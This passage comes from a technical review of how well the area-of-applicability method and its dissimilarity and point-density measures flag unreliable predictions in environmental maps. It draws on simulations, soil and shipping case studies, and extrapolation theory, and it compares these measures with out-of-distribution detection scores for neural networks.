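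Some evidence from real measurements also suggests that errors are larger where samples are sparse. In *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026), the tenth of samples with the largest errors account for about 40% of the total absolute error. These samples had an average of 8 other samples within a kilometre, compared with 87 for the rest. However, this is geographic density, whereas the LPD counts neighbours in predictor space.

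### Plant species in South America

Schumacher and colleagues also applied both measures to a map of plant species richness in South America. They had 703 training locations and selected five predictors: elevation, two measures of temperature and two of rainfall. The random forest had a cross-validated R² of 0.53 and an RMSE of 32 species.

The two measures agree across most of the continent. Patagonia, parts of the Andes and stretches of the west coast have high DIs and few or no similar training points. But the western Amazon has low DIs, so the AOA includes it, while its LPD is also low because only a handful of training sites have similar conditions. The error map from the LPD curve therefore shows higher errors in the Amazon rainforest than the map from the DI curve.

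No one knows the true number of species in every pixel, so the example can't show which error map is more accurate. It does give researchers a reason to collect more samples in the western Amazon, and they would not have found that reason from the DI alone.

### What the count depends on

The LPD uses the same threshold as the AOA, so it depends just as much on the folds. In the four-site example, holding out the dry and wet sites in turn raises the threshold from 0.75 to 1.0. The LPD of a site that matches D then rises from 2 to 3, although neither the site nor the training data has changed.

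This makes it hard to compare counts between models. In the simulation, the average LPD was 31 for the clustered sample and 18 for the random one, yet the model from the clustered sample had larger errors. Its threshold was almost twice as high, so the count for each pixel included training points from much farther away. Repeated sampling also raises the count. If a second team revisits the four sites and finds the same conditions, the LPD of the centre doubles to 8, provided that each site and its copy stay in the same fold. The new measurements reduce the noise but cover no new conditions. Because the same LPD can correspond to different errors in different models, a user needs the particular model's error curve to interpret it.

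The weights also matter because they determine the distances. Schumacher and colleagues report that different algorithms give identical LPDs if the weights and folds are the same. The LPDs differ slightly when each algorithm uses its own weights.

The simulated responses were simple combinations of two bell-shaped functions of the climate, without random noise, so gaps in the training data caused most of the errors. Schumacher and colleagues expect a weaker relationship between LPD and error where important predictors are missing, and they leave responses with several peaks or skewed distributions to future work. Adding noise would be especially useful, because averaging it out is one of the main reasons to want many neighbours.

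Computing time is another limit. A program can find the nearest training point with a search that skips most of the others, but for a full count it has to find every point within the threshold. CAST therefore leaves the LPD off by default. In the current manual, Meyer and colleagues describe one option that spreads the work over several processor cores and another that stops counting at a chosen number of neighbours. They warn that a capped count makes the error curve meaningless. With a cap of 10, for example, a place with 10 similar training points gets the same count as one with 100.

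The LPD does not currently change the boundary of the AOA, which requires only one training point within the threshold. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that the LPD could replace the DI in drawing the boundary. For instance, a rule that requires at least two similar training points would exclude the hot site and keep the centre. They also propose studying error curves that use the DI and the LPD together, which could distinguish a place with one identical neighbour from a place with one barely similar neighbour, even though both have an LPD of 1.

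## Whether flagged predictions are in fact worse

The area of applicability (AOA) is useful only if predictions tend to be worse outside it than inside. Simulated maps give the cleanest test, because the researcher knows the true value of every pixel.

### The 972 simulated maps

Meyer and Pebesma built their main test from climate data for Europe. They took six of 19 climate variables, condensed them into two combined axes, and made the response depend on each axis through a bell-shaped curve. Three centres and three widths for each curve gave 81 responses. For each response they drew random training sets of 25, 50, 75 and 100 points, three of each size, which makes 972 mapping tasks. In every task, they trained a random forest on all 19 variables, cross-validated it with ten random folds, and used it to predict the response at about 82,000 pixels.

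Averaged over the tasks, the RMSE inside the AOA matched the cross-validated RMSE, while the RMSE outside was considerably higher. Meyer and Pebesma describe in detail one task with 50 training points and a response that ranged from 0 to 1.

| | RMSE | Correlation of predicted and true values |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 0.08 | |
| Inside the AOA | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| All of Europe | 0.10 | 0.93 |
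| Outside the AOA | 0.44 | below 0 |

These figures imply that only about 3% of the pixels were outside the area of applicability, but the model's predictions there were worse than one would expect from guessing the average everywhere. The cross-validated R² was 0.95, so the response had a standard deviation of roughly 0.36. Guessing the average should give an RMSE of about that size, and the model's RMSE outside the area was 0.44.

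Across all of Europe, the dissimilarity index (DI) had a correlation of 0.71 with the absolute error, and 0.62 without the importance weights. The few pixels where the DI and the error are both very high push these correlations up. Inside the area of applicability (AOA), the DI is much less informative, which fits the average R² of 0.21 for the expected-error maps.

The setting favours the method, as Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge. The response was a noise-free function of six climate variables, all of which were among the predictors, and the same function applied from Portugal to Finland. A lack of similar training points, which the DI measures, was therefore almost the only possible source of error. Schumacher and colleagues found a similar contrast between predictions inside and outside the area of applicability, but their simulated responses were also noise-free.

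Noise in the response would make the errors inside and outside the AOA more similar. Suppose the response in the 50-point task also varied at random with a standard deviation of 0.3. Even if the forest learned just as well as before, its RMSE would be $\sqrt{0.07^2+0.3^2}\approx 0.31$ inside the AOA and $\sqrt{0.44^2+0.3^2}\approx 0.53$ outside. The error outside would then be 1.7 times the error inside, not six times.

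### Soil models moved between countries

Hateffard, Steinbuch and Heuvelink (2024), in *Evaluating the extrapolation potential of random forest digital soil mapping*, ran a harder test with real measurements. They used soil samples from Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Burkina Faso to predict the clay content, organic carbon and pH of the top 20 centimetres from 35 maps of climate, terrain and vegetation. For each property, they trained one random forest on each country and one on each group of three countries, then applied each model to the countries outside its training data. This gave 16 transfers per property, or 48 in total.

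In 25 of the 48 transfers to a new country, the model did worse than always predicting that country's average, and the highest R² was 0.28. In cross-validation, most of the models had an R² between 0.3 and 0.7. So extrapolation was risky, as the idea behind the AOA would suggest.

But the DI was poor at telling the bad transfers from the less bad ones. Hateffard and colleagues compared its average over each new country with three other measures:

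- the overlap in soil types between the two areas, from an existing soil atlas
- the "homosoil" share, which is the part of the new country whose climate, rock and terrain resemble those of some place in the training area
- the average width of the prediction intervals from a variant of the random forest

The table shows how each measure correlated with the R² of the transfers, with signs set so that a useful measure has a positive correlation.

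| Measure | Clay | Organic carbon | pH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil-type overlap | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Homosoil share | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| DI | 0.25 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Interval width | −0.19 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

Soil-type overlap and homosoil did best, although neither requires a trained model or soil samples. Hateffard and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they advise against using the AOA blindly.

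None of these correlations is strong evidence. With 16 independent transfers, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level, and these transfers are not independent because they share data. Country averages also hide differences between pixels. Hateffard and colleagues used the DI without the threshold, so they did not test whether the cross-validated error holds inside the AOA.

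The individual transfers are more revealing than the correlations. Organic carbon is in grams per kilogram of soil.

| Property and transfer | Average DI | RMSE, cross-validated | RMSE, new country | R², cross-validated | R², new country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon, Kenya to Nigeria | 2.57 | 15.29 | 6.96 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Carbon, Ethiopia to Nigeria | 1.17 | 16.26 | 13.63 | 0.53 | −1.92 |
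| Carbon, Nigeria to Burkina Faso | 0.52 | 6.00 | 6.23 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| pH, other three to Burkina Faso | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.71 | −0.37 |
| pH, Burkina Faso to Ethiopia | 8.77 | 0.58 | 1.31 | 0.15 | −0.40 |

Nigeria appears more than twice as different from the Kenyan carbon model's training data as from the Ethiopian model's, yet the Kenyan model's error there is only half as large, close to the 6.00 of a model trained on Nigerian soils. The Ethiopian model overestimates Nigerian carbon by 11.49 on average, and this bias accounts for about 70% of its squared error. The bias seems to arise because the model was trained on Ethiopian soils, which contain far more carbon (24.4 grams per kilogram on average, against 9.7 in Nigeria).

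Whether the cross-validated performance holds can also depend on the metric. The Ethiopian model's RMSE was lower in Nigeria than in cross-validation, but its R² fell sharply. Carbon varies much less in Nigeria than in Ethiopia, so an error that is tolerable in Ethiopia is larger than the differences a Nigerian map should show. The same happened in Burkina Faso, where pH and carbon vary little. A mapmaker who reports R² for an AOA therefore assumes that the response varies about as much there as in the training data, which the DI does not measure.

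The DI performs poorly partly because its values are being compared across models. Conditions in Burkina Faso, for example, are so uniform that a model trained there gives almost anywhere else a huge DI. The DI does somewhat better when the comparison is limited to the four models applied to the same country. The rank correlation between average DI and RMSE, calculated from the published figures, then averages 0.71 for pH, 0.35 for clay and −0.15 for organic carbon. These numbers are rough because each comparison involves only four models, but the DI seems more useful for choosing between training sets for one region than for predicting how well a given model will perform in other regions.

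When Hateffard and colleagues made the training data more varied by using three countries instead of one, the average DI fell for every new country, but only the pH predictions for Nigeria clearly improved.

### Global maps with nothing to check against

On the global maps that motivated the AOA, the flagged regions usually have no measurements, so nobody can calculate the error there. Ludwig, Moreno-Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and improving the transferability of current global spatial prediction models*, therefore asked whether better modelling could shrink the flagged area. They reproduced three maps, which an earlier conference abstract, *Global maps from local data* (2022), lists as nematode abundance, tree cover, and specific leaf area (a leaf's area divided by its dry weight).

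Ludwig and colleagues kept only the predictors that helped their models make predictions away from the training sites. The models then transferred better and lost no accuracy in densely sampled areas. The researchers still could not produce reliable maps without gaps. They blame the shortage of reference data for both the gaps and the difficulty of evaluating the maps.

Dropping predictors can enlarge the AOA, but the larger area is not always justified. Removing a predictor is an improvement if it only helps the forest identify individual training sites, because such a predictor increases distances in predictor space without adding useful information. But a predictor can also seem useless because it hardly varies among the sampled sites, like salinity in the earlier example. Removing it then makes unsampled regions appear similar to the training data, while the predictions there stay wrong.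 Reference data from those regions would distinguish the two cases, but many of the regions have none.

### Ships at other speeds

A failed prediction far from the training data does not prove that distance caused the failure. Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026), in *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, looked for the cause directly. They trained several kinds of models to predict cargo ships' yearly fuel consumption from tracking data and ship characteristics. The data included 2,443 yearly records for ships that carry dry bulk goods such as coal and ore. All the trained models predicted the fleet's total fuel consumption in a later year to within a few percent.

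The researchers then changed the speed of every ship at sea by up to 20% and kept the distances the same. According to the standard engineering formula, engine power rises with the cube of speed. A slower ship takes longer to arrive, so the fuel for a fixed distance rises roughly with the square of speed, and sailing 10% slower should save about 19% of the main engine's fuel. The pure machine-learning models, which had no built-in physics, predicted almost no change in fuel use. In an illustrative cost-benefit calculation, using their predictions turned the benefit of slower sailing into a loss.

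Kasahara and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance instead of the DI to measure how far these altered ships were from the training data. They counted the ships beyond the 95th percentile of the training distances, so 5% would be normal. With the main machine-learning model's inputs, the share was 6% for ships slowed by 10% and 5% for ships sped up by 10%. The models therefore got the effect of speed wrong even though the altered ships were not unusually far from the training data.

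To isolate the effect of extrapolation, the researchers retrained the models on fuel values calculated from the engineering formula, which contain no noise and no hidden causes. The tree-based models then departed from the formula only modestly, mostly at extreme speeds, so their inability to extrapolate explains just a small part of the original failure. Simulated measurement errors as large as the data allow did not reproduce the failure either, and correcting for ocean currents changed almost nothing. The last possible explanation came from a regression that kept the engineering equation but estimated its coefficients. It also responded too weakly to speed, because the coefficients that best fit the data imply an engine that becomes more efficient at high load. The researchers could not tell whether this reflects how companies report fuel or a real departure from the formula.

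Distance did work as a coarse warning. When models trained on one type of ship were used to predict another, at least 90% of the new ships were beyond the limit, and the machine-learning models made their largest errors. For milder changes, such as predicting the largest quarter of ships from the rest, the share of ships beyond the limit was only weakly related to the errors of the tree-based models.

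The benchmark for the altered speeds is a formula, because no ship sailed at those speeds. The formula overestimates the bulk fleet's reported fuel by 6.5%. When the researchers held out the slowest or fastest quarter of bulk ships, models that learned the effect of speed from data did better than those that set it to the formula's value. The machine-learning models may therefore be less wrong about speed than the comparison suggests.

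### False alarms

One of the two errors a distance measure can produce is a false alarm, where the model predicts well at a place outside the AOA. The Kenyan carbon model probably did so in Nigeria, where the average DI was 2.57.

The four-site example shows how false alarms arise. Suppose the number of nematodes is

$$y = 100 + 20\,T + R,$$

with temperature $T$ in degrees and rainfall $R$ in millimetres. The training sites then have 600 (A), 1,000 (B), 800 (C) and 1,200 (D) nematodes. The wet site, at 15 °C and 1,200 millimetres, had a DI of 1.0 and was outside the AOA. (This response makes rainfall even more important than before, which only moves the site farther out.) A linear model predicts 1,600 there. A random forest cannot exceed the highest training value, so its prediction is at most 1,200.

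| What happens beyond 800 mm | True value | Linear model | Forest that predicts 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance keeps rising | 1,600 | correct | 400 too low |
| Abundance levels off | 1,200 | 400 too high | correct |

The training data and the distance are the same in both rows. Each model predicts correctly if its form happens to match the response beyond the data.

Mathematicians can say more about when this works. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, study functions that are holomorphic, which means so smooth that a power series describes them around every point, even for complex inputs. They start from a known result for a single input. Suppose the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, the new ones extend to $\pm\omega$, and the model is a polynomial of degree $n$. With the helper function

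$$\zeta(\omega)=\omega+\sqrt{\omega^2-1},$$

the error on the new inputs is at most of the order of

$$n\left(\frac{\zeta(\omega)}{\rho}\right)^{n},$$

where $\rho$ is larger the farther the function stays smooth beyond the training range. Extrapolation works if $\zeta(\omega)<\rho$.

The functions $1/(x+3)$ and $1/(x+1.5)$ are both smooth between −1 and 1, but polynomial extrapolation to $\omega=2$, where $\zeta$ is 3.73, converges only for the first. That function's nearest breakdown is at −3, which gives $\rho=\zeta(3)=5.83$, so the bound shrinks by roughly a third with each additional degree. The second function breaks down at −1.5, which gives a $\rho$ of only 2.62. Each additional degree then multiplies the bound by about 1.4, and the polynomials themselves diverge. The new input is equally far from the training data in both cases, so no threshold on distance could accept one function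 and reject the other.

Even for the favourable function, small errors in fitting a polynomial of degree $n$ can grow by a factor of up to about $n\,\zeta(\omega)^n$ outside the training range, or roughly 3,600 when $n = 5$. Adcock and colleagues prove that stable extrapolation is possible with many inputs if the function is smooth enough, and smoother still in the later inputs. The error then keeps falling as the training set grows, however the new points are distributed within a certain box around the data.

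Their experiments support this. They trained neural networks on a standard test function that describes an electrical circuit with six inputs, then tested them on a box 1.3 times as wide as the training range in every direction. About 79% of the points in that box are outside the training range on at least one input. Training on ten times as much data still cut the error there by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 2.5 within the training range. For some functions, extrapolation succeeded even beyond the theory's limits.

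The results do not apply directly to environmental maps. Adcock and colleagues call holomorphy a strong assumption, and it fails for a species that disappears below a certain temperature. Their proofs cover polynomials and specially constructed neural networks. A random forest is constant beyond its outermost training points, so more data from the same range will not correct its predictions there.

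Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, point out that regions without data provide no information, so any statistical guarantee there requires additional assumptions. Flexible models make almost no such assumptions, and their behaviour in these regions is arbitrary. The review gives the example of weather models trained purely on data, which predict record-breaking events less well than physical models do.

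Meyer and Pebesma likewise take a high DI to mean that the error is unknown, not necessarily large. On this reading, a correct prediction at the wet site does not show that the flag was wrong, because nobody could have known beforehand which row of the table was true. A modeller who does know, perhaps from physics or experiments, has good reason to ignore the flag.

### Missed errors

The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because the map shows a prediction with no warning. It can happen even at a DI of 0.

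Suppose acidic soil also reduces the number of nematodes, by 300 for each unit of pH below 6.5. All four training sites have a pH of 6.5, so the formula above still describes them exactly. A linear model of temperature and rainfall fits them perfectly and also predicts each site correctly from the other three, which gives a cross-validated RMSE of 0. Now consider a new site with the temperature and rainfall of site D but a pH of 4.5. The model predicts 1,200 nematodes, but the true number is 600. The DI is 0, the lowest possible value, whatever the weights, because the new site matches D on every predictor.

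The measure can therefore fail when the predictors omit even one cause of the outcome. Adding soil pH to the predictors would not have helped here, because it never varied in the training data and constant predictors are removed before the calculation starts.

Concept shift can also make a prediction wrong without raising the DI, even when there is no hidden difference between places. If farmers start to plough site D more heavily and its nematodes fall from 1,200 to 600, the DI stays at 0 and the prediction at 1,200. Only new measurements of the response can reveal the change.

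A change in how the response is measured can look like a change in nature. The African soil data came from different surveys, periods and laboratories, which often used different methods, and Hateffard and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the large average biases. If two laboratories would report different carbon contents for the same soil, a model trained on one laboratory's data will be wrong about the other's samples, whatever their DI.

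Noise is less of a problem, provided it is equally strong everywhere. If abundance varies by 200 between sites with identical predictors, cross-validation includes that variation in the RMSE, and map users know to expect it. The RMSE is too low only where the response is noisier than at the training sites. Noise can differ between two regions with the same climate if one has uniform soils and the other has patchy soils, and predictors at one-kilometre resolution may not show the difference.

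A spurious predictor can cause prediction errors that the DI fails to flag. Suppose nematodes depend on soil moisture, and vegetation greenness follows moisture almost perfectly at the training sites. A model can then rely on greenness alone and give moisture an importance close to zero. In a new region, deep-rooted trees stay green above dry topsoil. Greenness there is similar to the training data, so the model predicts plenty of nematodes. Moisture is far outside the training data, but it has almost no weight in the distance, so the DI stays near 0.

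An unweighted distance would have flagged that region. Weighting by importance improved the DI in the simulation of Europe, where the forest had learned roughly the right relationship. Weighting does harm when the model relies on the wrong predictors, because the predictors it wrongly neglects then count for little in the distance too. A modeller can check for this by calculating the DI with and without weights and examining where the two differ.

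### A precondition, not a guarantee

Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that omitted factors may influence the response in some environments, and that parts of the AOA may have too few training points for reliable predictions. They therefore call the AOA "a precondition for reliable predictions" and not a guarantee.

Even "precondition" is too strong a word when applied to accuracy, since the linear model can be exactly right at the wet site. The word fits evidence better, because cross-validation has not tested the model at distances comparable to those outside the AOA.

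How much this leaves of the claim that the cross-validated error holds inside can be worked out. Divide the DI into ranges. Let $p_g$ be the share of held-out points in range $g$ and $m_g$ their mean squared error. Let $q_g$ and $m'_g$ be the same quantities for the pixels inside the AOA. Then

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{map}}-\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{cv}}=\underbrace{\sum_g (q_g-p_g)\,m_g}_{\text{different mix of distances}}+\underbrace{\sum_g q_g\,(m'_g-m_g)}_{\text{different error at the same distance}}.$$

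The AOA limits the difference in the mix of distances between cross-validation and the map by removing pixels at distances that cross-validation did not reach. Using folds that match the map, or weighting the held-out errors, can reduce the difference that remains. In the earlier example with two ranges of DI, the difference in the mix alone raised the RMSE from 134 to 224.

None of these methods can measure the difference at the same distance, which includes the effects of the omitted causes, the concept shift and the extra noise. If the relationship in the mapped region has shifted so that every true value is 200 lower than the model has learned, and the other errors average out to zero, the RMSE in the example rises further, from 224 to 300. The DI of every pixel and the cross-validated error stay the same.

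In the simulations, the same function linked the predictors to the response everywhere, so the error at a given distance was unlikely to differ much between the training sites and the map. The close agreement inside the AOA is therefore good evidence that the method handles the mix of distances, but not that real relationships stay constant across regions. The African soil results suggest that they often do not. The claim that cross-validated error holds inside the AOA is best limited to places where the relationship between predictors and response is the same as at the training sites, and even there it holds only approximately and on average.

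Researchers can test that condition with modest fieldwork. If they measure the response at 50 randomly chosen places inside the AOA and the errors are roughly normally distributed, the RMSE from those places will typically be within about 10% of the true RMSE. A bias like the one in the example, which raised the RMSE from 224 to 300, would be easy to detect.

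## How the measure relates to out-of-distribution detection

Machine learning researchers study a closely related problem called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Most of their methods are for neural networks that sort images or texts into classes instead of predicting a number. For example, an OOD detector is meant to flag a photograph of an aeroplane given to a network trained on cats and dogs. The network itself will label the photograph as one or the other, much as the nematode model returns a number for the Sahara.

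### Scores, thresholds and tests

A detector gives every input a score, with higher scores for inputs that seem more familiar. The usual threshold is the score that about 95% of familiar inputs exceed, and the detector flags everything below it. Setting this threshold requires no foreign inputs.

To test a detector, researchers take a familiar dataset and a foreign one and check how well the score separates them. They often report the FPR95, which is the share of foreign inputs that pass the 95% threshold. The other common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a random familiar input has a higher score than a random foreign one:

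$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P\big(s(x_{\text{familiar}})>s(x_{\text{foreign}})\big),$$

where ties count half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two foreign ones score 0.7 and 0.5, the familiar input has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

### Three scores

A neural network works in layers, each of which turns a list of numbers into a new list. The embedding $f(x)$ of an input $x$ is one of these lists, usually the one just before the final layer. Inputs that the network treats alike have embeddings that lie close together. The final layer uses the embedding to calculate a number $z_c$ for each class $c$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities.

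Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the largest of these probabilities as the score:

$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x)=\max_c \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'}e^{z_{c'}}}.$$

The score is 0.94 if the final layer gives three classes the values 4, 1 and 0, and 0.33 if the three values are equal. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the score separated familiar images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. The probabilities themselves can be badly misleading. A network for handwritten digits gave random noise an average score of 0.91, but the score still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90 because the digits usually scored higher.

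Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to embeddings. They calculated the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes:

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}f(x_i),\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(f(x_i)-\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\mu_c)^{T}.$$

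Here $N_c$ is the number of training inputs in class $c$ and $N$ the total. The score is the negative squared distance to the closest class mean:

$$s_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x)=-\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c).$$

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and pictures of house numbers as the foreign data, the softmax score detected 32% of the house numbers at the 95% threshold, and the Mahalanobis score detected 55%. Lee and colleagues raised the Mahalanobis figure to 96% by slightly altering each input and combining the scores from several layers.

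The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms one oval cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested whether the embeddings of each class were normally distributed and found that they were not. Their own score makes no assumption about the shape. It rescales every embedding to length 1, $z=f(x)/\lVert f(x)\rVert$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training embedding $z_{(k)}$:

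$$s_{\text{neighbour}}(x)=-\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert.$$

With $k=50$ for CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 29% over five foreign datasets, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis score and 58% for the softmax score on the same network. The Mahalanobis score also varied widely between datasets, with an FPR95 of 9% on house numbers and 84% on photographs of places.

### Where these scores stand in 2026

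More recent benchmarks are less encouraging. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 scores on 56 networks with the same architecture, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but with different training methods. No score was best in every case. The nearest-neighbour score reached an average AUROC of 0.88. The match between score and network mattered more than the choice of either alone, and several scores worked best on networks trained with the standard method, on which their developers had probably tested them.

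Some foreign images are much harder to detect. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its foreign images from inside ImageNet's own validation set. The best combination of network and score still lets 64.4% of them pass the 95% threshold. For every network, some version of the Mahalanobis score is the best or within 2.3 points of the best.

The benchmark closest to environmental mapping is *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026), which tests regression networks that predict properties of materials, such as the refractive index. *MOOD* kept a whole group of materials out of training, such as all carbides or all cubic crystals, and treated it as out-of-distribution. Over 264 combinations of property, network and group, the 15 detection scores had average AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.53. The nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores both averaged about 0.51, hardly better than guessing. Yu and colleagues point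 out that training a network to predict a number does not arrange its embeddings around class boundaries, whereas training an image classifier often does.

### The nearest-neighbour score and the dissimilarity index

Both the nearest-neighbour score and the dissimilarity index (DI) measure how far a new input is from nearby training points and apply a threshold to that distance.

| | DI and AOA | Nearest-neighbour OOD score |
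|---|---|---|
| Space | predictors | embeddings |
| Weighting | importance of each predictor | none, though training shapes the embedding |
| Neighbours | the nearest | the $k$-th nearest, such as the 50th |
| Normalisation | standardised predictors, distance divided by the mean distance between training points | every embedding rescaled to length 1 |
| Threshold | upper whisker of the training DIs, measured across folds | score that keeps about 95% of familiar inputs |

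The dissimilarity index (DI) works with any type of model, since every model has predictors. The nearest-neighbour score on embeddings works only with neural networks, but it needs no separate weights because the embeddings already emphasise the information the network uses. Computing the DI on embeddings combines the two approaches.

A $k$ of 50 is one in a thousand of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The same share of the 1,876 squares behind the nematode map would be about two. A larger $k$ makes the score less dependent on a single odd training point, but it is not always better. The best-performing score in the benchmark of Yu and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.53, was the cosine similarity to the nearest training embedding. It ranks inputs exactly as the score of Sun and colleagues would with $k=1$.

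Rescaling an embedding to length 1 keeps only its direction. Sun and colleagues found this step essential for their score, but it would be a mistake in predictor space. In the example with four training sites, a new site at 30 °C with 1,400 millimetres of rain has the weighted coordinates (6, 8), and training site D has (1.5, 2). The new site has a DI of 1.9, which puts it far outside the area of applicability (AOA). But both sites lie in the same direction from the mean, so rescaling would reduce the distance between them to zero.

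The AOA and OOD detection can use similar threshold rules, but for different purposes. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) measures the distance from every reference point to its own $k$-th neighbour and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of these distances exceeds it. With a share of 5% and $k=1$, this is the same rule as in the 2020 preprint on the AOA when every training point is its own fold. But the AOA's threshold marks where a particular cross-validated error applies, whereas an OOD threshold is set for an acceptable rate of false alarms, without reference to the model's error.

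### Foreign inputs and wrong predictions

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that come from outside the training distribution, so checking its results requires only knowing where each input came from. The area of applicability (AOA) estimates where the model's stated error still holds, which has to be checked by comparing predictions with true values.

One of the networks that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Its softmax score separated film reviews from product reviews, which are out of distribution, with an AUROC of 0.95. But the network may well classify a review that calls a toaster terrible correctly, because the word means the same in both kinds of review. It can also easily misclassify a film review that praises the acting and mocks the plot, even though that review is in distribution.

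Suppose such a network is right about 90% of 900 film reviews and 88% of 100 product reviews, or 89.8% overall. A perfect OOD detector would discard all the product reviews and raise the accuracy to 90%. A method that discarded 100 of the 102 reviews the network got wrong would raise it to 99.8%, even though it might be useless for telling film reviews from product reviews.

Models often predict well on foreign inputs. In 111 of the 264 cases that Yu and colleagues examined, the network's average error was no higher on foreign materials than on familiar ones. In the other 153, distance-based scores tended to detect foreign materials better when the network's error increased more. On their fitted line, the cosine score's AUROC rises by about 0.18 each time the error doubles, but the size of the error increase explained less than half of the variation in AUROC.

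### The critique by Li and colleagues

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that detectors based on classifiers cannot reliably recognise foreign inputs, and that better scores will not solve the problem. The softmax score measures whether the network is uncertain between familiar classes, and distance scores measure whether an embedding is unusual, but an input can be foreign without either being true.

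They argue against using distances because a network learns only the features it needs to tell its own classes apart. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so the embeddings of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.54.

To find out how much any score could achieve, they trained a linear classifier on embeddings labelled as familiar or foreign. A real detector has no such labels. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder datasets, and Li and colleagues regard the remaining error as irreducible. (Strictly, a nonlinear classifier might do better, but when Yu and colleagues tried both kinds on materials, the results were almost the same.)

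The Mahalanobis score also fell well short of the labelled classifier. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average when Li and colleagues kept only the directions in the embedding that best revealed a particular foreign dataset. But the best directions for one foreign dataset made the score worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of foreign input to expect.

The softmax score fails for different reasons. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, which lowers the network's confidence even though the photographs are familiar. The AUROC for separating them from foreign images was only about 0.6. The network was also as confident about striped textures as about familiar images, although the textures belong to none of its classes. Across 14 networks, the softmax score and similar scores had an average FPR95 above 60%.

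Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies:

- Larger networks with more training data do better, but even the largest one they tried had an irreducible error of more than 5% on a hard dataset.
- Training the network to be unsure about a collection of foreign images improved detection on most benchmarks. It also cost more than 10% of the accuracy on altered versions of familiar images, which users would want the network to handle.
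- Adding a class for "anything else" works only if its training examples resemble the foreign inputs that turn up later. A network that knew keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice.

Estimating the density of the familiar data is no general solution either. In their example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and foreign ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives inputs near 0 the highest density, which works out to an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the mean very far to the left simply ranks lower values as more familiar, and its AUROC is 0.92, the best possible. The reason is that the odds of an input being foreign depend on two densities:

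$$\frac{P(\text{foreign}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid \text{foreign})}{p(x\mid \text{familiar})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{foreign})}{P(\text{familiar})}.$$

Someone who has only the familiar data can estimate only the denominator of the first fraction. Mapmakers, unlike the builders of an image classifier, know the predictor values of every pixel before they make a prediction. They could therefore train a classifier to distinguish the map's pixels from the training sites and use it to estimate the ratio directly. The ratio would show where the map's predictor values differ from the sample's, but not whether the predictions there are wrong.

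The overlap between cats and dogs is also a problem for the AOA's aim. A network without a dog class will always mislabel a dog, so a measure based on its embeddings would miss both the foreign input and the error. The DI avoids this loss of information because it uses the original predictors, but it has a similar weakness when it gives a predictor almost no weight or when the modeller has left one out.

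### Replies and later evidence

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, supported the critique of classifiers but found a generative method that works. They altered recordings of brain activity to mimic accidents that can happen in a clinic, such as a wrong sampling rate or swapped electrodes. The softmax score and three similar ones performed about as well as guessing in most conditions.

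Bomatter and Gouk also trained a generative model, which learns the distribution of the recordings without using any diagnoses. Its plain likelihood sometimes failed as badly as Li and colleagues would expect. For heavily smoothed recordings the AUROC was 0.02, so the model assigned nearly all of them a higher likelihood than the originals. Another test converts each recording back into the random noise from which the model would generate it, then checks whether that noise looks as it should. This test had an AUROC above 0.9 in 10 of 15 conditions, but Bomatter and Gouk had developed it with a colleague. Results for artificial alterations also may not carry over to new hospitals or patients.

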